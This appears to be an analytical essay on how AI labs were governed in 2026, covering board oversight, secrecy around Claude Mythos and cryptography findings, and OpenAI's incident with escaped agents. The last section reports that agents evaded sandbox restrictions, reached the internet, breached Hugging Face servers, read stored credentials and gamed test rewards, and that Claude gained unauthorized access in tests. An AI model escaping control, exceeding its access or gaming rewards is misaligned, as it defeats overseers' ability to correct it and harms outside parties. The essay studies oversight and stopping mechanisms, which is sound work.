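The government also acted in haste. Its lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions, finding that the department had probably retaliated illegally against Anthropic for its public criticism and had skipped safeguards that Congress required. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the department free to choose another supplier.

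In late August a California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that one two to one. The decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

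### Where the boards were

The public record of the dispute shows no involvement by Anthropic's or OpenAI's board. Amodei's two statements, OpenAI's announcement and the court's chronology of the negotiations don't mention a board decision, and Frenkel and colleagues place Amodei with his executives, not his directors, as the deadline approached. These accounts also don't show that Anthropic's trust took part. Either chief executive may have consulted his directors privately.

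Both boards had time to play a role in these decisions. Anthropic's directors could have considered the two exceptions at any point after the fall, approved them, and left Amodei to negotiate the wording. OpenAI had only about two and a half days between Altman's first call and the announcement, which is short for a contract about surveillance and weapons but long enough for its board to meet by telephone.

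### The speed argument at its strongest

The best case for speed starts with how quickly AI changes. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the major AI developers. Congress, by contrast, can take several years to act on a single problem. Amodei was writing about governments, but a defender of executive discretion can make a similar argument about company directors. Directors who meet every few months and have other jobs may judge each new model by what the previous one could do.

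Competition makes the problem worse if rivals are only months apart. Suppose a lab has a four-month lead, about 17 weeks, and has to make nine major decisions in sequence. If approval adds two weeks to each, the lab loses 18 weeks, more than its entire lead, even though no single delay looked serious. If it was also the most careful lab, a less careful one is now ahead.

Some opportunities also expire. The other party to a negotiation may set a deadline that a committee cannot meet, or may give up on a company whose representative lacks the authority to agree. The company then loses the opportunity, even if the committee would later have made the right decision.

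The arithmetic holds only if work stops during the board's review. If engineers keep testing and preparing, two weeks of review may delay the project by only a day or two. A chief executive who needs the board's consent also has a good excuse to reject an artificial deadline, and can blame the directors for refusing terms he didn't want.

Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the pace of AI. He wants outside experts to test the most capable models and the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. He thinks slow institutions need to get faster rather than leave companies to decide alone.

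### How computer companies made fast decisions

Management researchers already commonly claimed that centralized power produces faster decisions when Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford examined the idea in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989). She studied eight microcomputer companies with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and IBM's arrival were upending the industry. Her team interviewed and surveyed every top manager at each company and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. She timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

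Four companies took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and 18 months. Eisenhardt compared them in pairs to see what the fast ones had in common.

The fast teams used more information than most of the slow ones, but of a different kind. They followed current figures on orders, cash and engineering progress, and most held two or three operations meetings a week. One slow team spent about six months forecasting technical trends. Eisenhardt suggests that constant attention to current figures helped executives notice problems early and gave them better intuitions about large decisions.

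The fast teams also considered several alternatives at once, whereas most of the slow teams turned to a second option only after the first had failed. A company she calls Zap negotiated with several potential partners while preparing a bank loan and a stock offering. When its first choice withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second. The Pentagon did much the same in February 2026, since Michael was negotiating with OpenAI before the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

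The chief executives of all four fast companies took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced counselors. At one company nobody fit that role, so the new chief executive hired a consultant he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow companies had no counselor, and the fourth relied on two executives in their early thirties.

Eisenhardt found no link between centralized power and speed. Some autocrats were fast and others slow. The chief executive of a company she calls Alpha took 12 months to decide on a new product. He worked alone on one for most of that time, but his whole team rejected it. With the annual meeting approaching, he picked another without consulting anyone and, in his words, "shoved it down their throats".

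Eisenhardt's results support giving one person the final decision. The fast teams tried to reach consensus, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president. At the slowest company, an executive said that consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". But these disagreements were among managers, and Eisenhardt did not test whether a board's veto slows a company down. At one slow company, pressure from the board forced the managers to choose a strategy.

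Eight companies are too few to settle the matter, especially since Eisenhardt derived her propositions from the same cases that support them. She calls her evidence that fast decisions improved performance "tenuous", and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors. "Fast" in her study meant months, so the study offers little evidence about a decision due by Friday. It is more relevant to the claim that boards will slow a lab down over a year. On that question, it suggests that good information and prepared alternatives matter more than who holds the power.

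### Which delays concentrated authority removes

Concentrated authority removes the delay of waiting for someone's consent, but not the time it takes to gather facts or carry out the decision.

Concentrated authority can't speed up fact-finding much. Amodei could have overruled everyone at Anthropic and still not known whether Claude could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. It may even slow fact-finding down. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) found that autocratic chief executives engaged in office politics and provoked it in their subordinates, and Eisenhardt thinks such politics restricts the flow of information. Concentrated authority also does little to speed up execution. Trump and Hegseth could decide in an afternoon to drop Claude, but they still gave the military six months to replace it.

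The share of time an executive saves by skipping consent therefore depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a release needs 30 days of testing, five days of review by directors and 60 days of preparation. Skipping the review saves five days out of 95, or about 5%. Now suppose engineers catch a model doing serious damage and can cut off its access within minutes. If they have to wait five hours for a quorum, the wait accounts for nearly all the delay.

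Overseers can avoid even that wait by consenting in advance. A board can authorize the engineer on duty to shut down a model under stated conditions, then review the decision the next day. Fixed prohibitions don't require a wait either. Anthropic told the military beforehand about its two limits on the use of Claude, and by Michael's account the military would have needed to call only for an exception.

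## Secrecy over Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings, 2026

A board that consents in advance adds no delay, but its members still have to know what they are consenting to. Supporters of executive discretion object that every extra person who knows about a dangerous capability makes it harder to keep secret. AI companies faced this problem twice in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and let only selected organizations use it. Later in the year Anthropic and OpenAI told the government they had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and the public heard nothing for months.

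### A model for selected organizations

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Anthropic held the model back to give software makers time to repair their products first.

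The access program, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, had 11 outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. By June the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). At that point Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, after working with the US government, the security industry and its existing partners.

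Anthropic set the conditions for joining. Its trustees advised it on Mythos but could not have ordered it to add or drop a participant. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, and Broadcom supplies it with chips. Almost anyone would include these companies, because so many people depend on their products. But early access could give the two security companies an advantage over their competitors, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic passed over a company with a better claim to a place.

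The government later gained a say in who could use these models. In June Anthropic gave a small group of partners a successor, Mythos 5, but then had to suspend access for a time. Anthropic restored access to a set of US organizations after the government gave its approval and lifted export controls, according to announcements listed on the page for its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, saying that the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model would go first to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

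### How large was the advance?

A company that restricts a model also restricts who can check its claims about the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who summed up Anthropic's position as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". He suspected hype. Anthropic was preparing to go public that year, so it stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model.

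A few outsiders could evaluate Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and published its conclusions, which gave the public a second opinion from testers who weren't selling it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program misbehave. For exploits, it combined about 15 tests into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

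The gain in finding flaws was much harder to measure. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that companies would have to repair flaws much faster if everyone had access to those abilities.

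Anthropic therefore had reason to be cautious, but the restriction could only help for a limited time. By mid-May, outside testing suggested that a specialized OpenAI model was already as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI thinks some comparisons understated Mythos's abilities because the testers had used an early version. Even by the estimate more favorable to Anthropic, its lead was only months.

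### The cryptography findings

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos but talked openly about what the model could do. Its researchers used Mythos to find two new attacks on cryptographic methods, which the company published in July. Neither attack affected any system in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The findings that caused the December dispute did affect encryption in use. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had made them separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies told the US government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress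 than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The administration asked the labs to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two anonymous sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

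On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected systems.

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They would also strengthen the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't mention a pause, and they approvingly cited an argument against slowing research. The next day Altman said on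 a podcast that who sees such work was a choice "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The denial is too general to settle whether the agency had asked for a pause in this one field.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

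The argument the companies cited came from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports the caution because defenders may need time to work out what a weakness means and repair the affected systems. She also welcomes closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers.

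Goldwasser opposes slowing research for two reasons. First, people trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it, so stopping the attempts removes the grounds for trust. Second, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. An adversary may find the same weakness while the people who could have warned everyone wait for permission. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

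The December findings support her point about containment, since two companies made theirs independently. The officials' worry about theft is a fair reply, because a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced. Which consideration matters more depends on how soon someone else would produce the same results. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause would have used up most of the American lead in this field if Chinese labs were working on the same problems throughout, but much less of it if they were further behind or were counting on stolen American work.

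Clearances could also exclude people needed for the research. American labs employ many foreign experts, and Geo News reports that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work. Better security at the labs would reduce the risk of theft without excluding these experts, though the government would have to trust the companies to provide it.

### The argument for telling almost nobody

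Attackers can use a weakness until someone repairs it, so letting them learn of it early is dangerous. Anyone who knows about it may tell a friend, lose a laptop or be targeted by a spy. Even a debate that leaves out the method can do damage, because researchers elsewhere who learn that an attack exists will know it is worth looking for, and may work out from the details of the debate where to look. A defender of executive discretion concludes that the chief executive should tell only the people needed to do the work, and should not submit the decision to a board.

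The December announcement gives some support to the worry about debate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how specialists tried to infer what the companies had found. One of them looked at which methods the NSA's guidance singled out. Officials may have given something away even though they had tried not to reveal anything specific.

How much telling overseers raises the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before defenders can repair the weakness. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With five people this is about 5%, and telling five overseers nearly doubles it to about 10%. With 50 people it is 39.5%, and telling five overseers raises it to 42.5%. A finding at a frontier lab probably involves dozens of researchers, engineers and security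 staff before anyone has to decide what to disclose. Overseers can also manage with less information than the researchers. A director deciding whether to suspend a project needs to know what the model can do and how sure the researchers are, but she doesn't need a working attack.

People at several companies and at least two government bodies knew about the cryptography findings, yet the findings stayed secret for months. Much of what then reached the press concerned the pause and the proposed rules. Geo News reports that researchers at the labs were frustrated by the pause, and its two sources were plainly familiar with the objections to it. Some technical information also got out. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him which standard was affected, but the press accounts don't include a method for attacking it.

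This is reasonable evidence for keeping a dangerous method from the public for a while, but weak evidence for keeping the problem's existence from a company's own directors. Directors can question the chief executive, and overrule him if they have the power to, without telling anyone else what they know. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement described consulting the government but didn't mention their boards, Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee.

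### What happened when Congress kept secrets

The US Congress has tried this kind of oversight on a large scale. In the 1970s, after investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders, the Senate and the House each created a permanent intelligence committee. Members and their cleared staff hear about secret programs in closed sessions, and Congress can cut off a program's funding. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit the briefing to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees.

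Members of Congress have occasionally leaked. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after he let a reporter see an unpublished draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant, which many people thought the public ought to know. But two of the largest leaks of recent decades came from a soldier, Chelsea Manning, and an intelligence contractor, Edward Snowden. Both had access through their jobs, much as a lab's researchers do.

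The committees' failures to object are more troubling. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on an NSA program that intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants. Secrecy rules kept him from using his staff, so he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He put a copy of the letter in a safe. The program continued, and the public learned about it only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

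Senator Ron Wyden understood the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records well enough to object. In 2011 he warned that people would be stunned when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but he wasn't allowed to explain publicly what he meant. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it.

The Senate committee did better when it had documents and staff. Its investigators reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of detainees. In 2014, more than five years after the interrogation program ended, the committee published a summary concluding that the agency had misled Congress about its methods.

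A director who hears about a new model from the chief executive and has no one to ask whether the account is right would have the same problem as Rockefeller. A cleared technical adviser could help the board check the account, but would be one more person who might leak it. Wyden had better information, but he couldn't stop the program himself or tell the voters who might have pressured the people who could stop it. So a director who has to keep a secret needs more formal power than one who is free to resign and explain why. OpenAI's safety committee has formal power over releases, though pausing research is a different decision. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors they elect.

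The NSA had the expertise that Rockefeller lacked, and apparently enough influence to get three companies to stop. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness that endangers banks may also be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. He would prefer that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, speaking for the government.

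VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he largely approves of it. A regulator that works in secret can stop a reckless chief executive. But the public then has to trust the regulator as it previously had to trust the company, and the intelligence committees are responsible for noticing if that trust is misplaced.

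### Who checks whether a company is being fair

Secrecy does harm even when everyone involved behaves well. Soghoian writes that the experts who know about the cryptography findings have, as he understands it, promised to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. That left people who run hospitals, banks and websites to make plans based on rumors. He worries that they will rush to replace their encryption in a panic, which costs more than a planned replacement and can take important systems offline.

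If only the company knows what its model can do, no one else can judge whether it is using that knowledge fairly. At the extreme, exclusive access to a very capable model could help its owner seize power. More ordinarily, the company may be tempted to use its position to choose whose software gets repaired first, or to protect its own systems before its competitors know they have a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and they knew why they needed to hurry before most other companies did.

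A company could also make money from the secret. The announcement of 2 December set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Anyone who knew about the findings in October could have bet on that fall. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and most people at the labs would presumably be appalled by the idea. But outsiders could not tell an honest company from a dishonest one while the secret lasted.

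The joint statement has a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the government promptly, but they are withholding the dates that outsiders would need to check this. The dates could help an adversary estimate how much work the discoveries took, which may be a good reason to keep them from the public but not from a director with a security clearance. If the companies gave someone outside management a dated record of each finding, who learned about it and what they did next, an investigator could later check for favoritism or insider trading without exposing the weakness now.

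## Crisis response to OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not know what some of their own models were doing. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing evaded the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

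The incident led to government investigations and calls to slow AI development. It also tests the crisis argument for executive discretion, which is that an emergency needs one commander who can act without a vote.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that reconstructs what its staff saw and did.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
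| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The agents had crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that they had taken control of it | Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Hacking tests restarted |
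| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the service they had misused but was still testing the same model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some of that model's training took place while the first message board existed, and that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

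From 11 to 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to get credit for test problems they had not solved in the intended way. At OpenAI's request, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted 1,200 agents on the message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

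Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were involved.

Even then OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July they shut down one more version they had missed.

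### The case for one commander

An out-of-control AI system can do more damage the longer it runs. A group needs time to meet, understand the problem and agree, and its members may give conflicting orders in the meantime. Stopping a system that turns out to be harmless usually means losing some work, but stopping a dangerous one too late may achieve nothing. Supporters of executive discretion conclude that one person should give the orders and everyone else should follow them, leaving any argument about whether the orders were right until the danger has passed.

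Firefighters work roughly this way. California's fire services developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies struggled to coordinate during large fires. The system normally puts a single incident commander in charge. But the agency that grants the commander this authority can replace him, and a safety officer can immediately halt a dangerous activity.

Other industries spread the power to stop much more widely. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, and rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the countdown. Both stops are fast because many people can order them.

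The crisis argument combines the power to coordinate the response with the power to order a stop, though different people could hold them. It is a good reason to have one person coordinate, but a much weaker reason to let only that person order a stop, because he may be asleep, uninformed or reluctant. Letting more people order a stop does produce more false alarms. These do little harm if they interrupt an internal test, but a lot if they shut down a product that millions of people rely on.

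### Did anyone wait for permission?

OpenAI described no vote, quorum or veto in its account of the incident. Nobody was refused a request to stop the test on 27 June, and the on-call staff thought a stop was unnecessary. Altman could presumably have ordered one at any time, so OpenAI already had the concentrated authority that proponents of the crisis argument recommend. The company hasn't said when he first heard about the agents.

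The main problem was that knowledge of the agents' behavior was scattered across the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders found it again in June. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the model's misbehavior as a software fault, repaired the software, and let the tests continue.

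The timing supports this explanation. About 54 days passed between the first unauthorized internet access that staff noticed, around 26 May, and the stop on 19 July. The five and a half hours between the last alert and the stop were about 0.4% of that period. A commander with complete authority could have saved some of those hours, which mattered because the agents used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. But even then, OpenAI doesn't describe anyone waiting for consent, and responders were still trying to work out what the alert meant.

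All three alerts also came on a weekend, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. What the engineer on duty knows and is allowed to do matters most at such times.

OpenAI had also been using another long-running model internally, for work that included mathematics research. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that staff monitoring a limited rollout saw the model take actions that users had not authorized. OpenAI halted access, added tests based on the failures, and later restored limited use. The company had the same chief executive in both incidents, but it was monitoring this model and not the one it failed to stop. The comparison is only suggestive, because it isn't clear how quickly OpenAI halted access.

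OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but did not run it on the hacking tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved the software knowing what had happened.

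Anthropic had also missed incidents in its own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's leaders didn't know about these cases at the time, so they could not have responded to them then, however much authority they had.

A defender of discretion could reply that a single commander would have brought the scattered reports together. If one person had received every report of misbehavior, he might have known about the May and June observations when the service crashed in July. This is a good argument for giving one person that job, but that person doesn't need to be the chief executive or free from oversight.

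### Missing information or bad judgment?

Missing information explains only part of the response. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using an unauthorized message board and moving through the internal network. This was enough to justify stopping a test, but they decided against it. The tests also restarted on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI writes only that the tests "resumed" and doesn't say who approved the restart.

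The restart was an expansive action, and delaying it would have done fairly little harm. If it had needed approval from someone outside the team running the tests, that person might have asked whether anyone else had seen these agents misbehave, and the May team could have answered. A hurried reviewer might have approved the restart anyway, but there was no emergency that day, and OpenAI has not mentioned a competitor's deadline.

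OpenAI's own account is the main source for these decisions, and the company has an interest in how they look. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the May sightings, the advice of 27 June and the response to the July outage, which reveal the most about the company's management.

Some critics think most discussion of the incident neglects corporate responsibility. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that OpenAI had overlooked "basic cybersecurity practices", but treats the agents' tendency to adopt their own goals and hide their actions as the graver concern. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this emphasis presents a failure of corporate oversight as a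 technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior may end up making the company's defense for it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model that looks for ways around its restrictions is dangerous even if the company is also careless to continue the test after seeing this behavior. The critics have the stronger argument about accountability, because only people can be held responsible for the decision to continue.

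Outsiders still can't tell who at OpenAI decided to continue on 27 June or to restart on 7 July, even though a single executive was formally in charge. Hamilton thought that having a single executive would make it easier to assign blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before anyone acts on an important decision, companies record the name of the person responsible, who challenged the decision and what they said. Naming an on-call engineer in public could be cruel and make others afraid to report problems. Under their proposal, the full record would go to an outside supervisor, and the public would see a summary naming whoever made the decision but not those who challenged it.

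### Making a stop the default

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a test or training run and who can approve a restart. It also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts, under which the people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If OpenAI had applied this rule on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the test if the alert counted as serious enough. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so they couldn't have called it a false alarm. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 p.m. UTC, about two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. The rule might have been harder to follow that day because the responders did not yet know which test was causing the alert.

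OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down dangerous activity automatically. A board can consent to such shutdowns in advance, without slowing anyone down. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of stock exchanges, which already halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount. An automatic stop is faster than any commander, so in the most urgent cases the need for speed is a reason to rely on a rule rather than a person. People would still have to decide what triggers the stop and when it's safe to start again.

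OpenAI also made slower and more expensive decisions after the incident. It paused reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its systems by then, so this wasn't a repeat of 7 July. But the public again had no way to know who had approved the restart, or whether anyone outside management could have prevented it.

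### Whether the safety committee could have stepped in

The obvious candidate is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the October 2025 agreement with California, the committee can halt a release that Altman or his delegate has approved. It had four members that autumn, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

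The committee has used its influence over releases. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The committee's power over releases has some substance by that standard, but requests that management accepts don't show what would happen if management refused one.

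Delaware's attorney general negotiated matching terms, and WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces her summary. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can order the company to reduce a risk through steps "up to and including halting the release" of a model. It is much less clear whether the committee can stop a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the committee had no release to halt.

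These words arguably let the committee demand better monitoring of a test, or insist that it stop until the monitoring works, since training and testing are part of development. But the summary mentions halting only releases, and OpenAI's lawyers could say that this is the strongest measure available. The broader reading seems more natural, since a power to require safety measures during development would be odd if it excluded stopping a test, the simplest measure. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract language, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

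OpenAI's safety policies leave a similar gap. The Preparedness Framework covers models used internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this second policy is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaking under California law, but it largely applies to models released outside the company.

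The committee could not have used even an undisputed power on 27 June if nobody had told it what was happening. There is no public evidence that it knew about the agents before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which gives it a role in preventing future incidents but isn't evidence that it could have interrupted the attack.

The company's directors could also have intervened, since they can give orders to the chief executive. On safety and security issues, the agreements hold them to a stricter standard than ordinary public benefit law does, requiring them to consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, so an employee who thought the directors had violated this requirement presumably could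 not sue to enforce it and would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

### How independent are the overseers?

For most of the year after the restructuring, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The arrangement at least means that the foundation's directors know the business, which OpenAI's board in 2023 often did not. But directors who approved a risky plan as members of the company's board are unlikely to condemn it later as directors of the foundation.

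David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards during this period, also run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain considers this a possible conflict of interest. Any conflict may be mild, since customers also suffer if the product is unsafe.

The foundation itself has a larger financial interest. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion, and plans to spend money from it on charity. Kolter's separate seat protects him from the company's board meetings, but he still helps govern a foundation whose wealth depends on the company's value. If his committee delays an important model, the foundation may have less to give away. A director could sincerely believe that the money will do more good than the delay, so this pressure is harder to notice than a personal bribe.

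The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely mainly on the people it supervises to learn what is going wrong. In July, the leaders handling the incident at OpenAI lacked the most important facts, so even honest answers from them could have misled the committee.

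#### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. Stokel-Walker reports that he also attends the company's board meetings as an observer, without a vote. His appointment appears to satisfy a condition that gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, as described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

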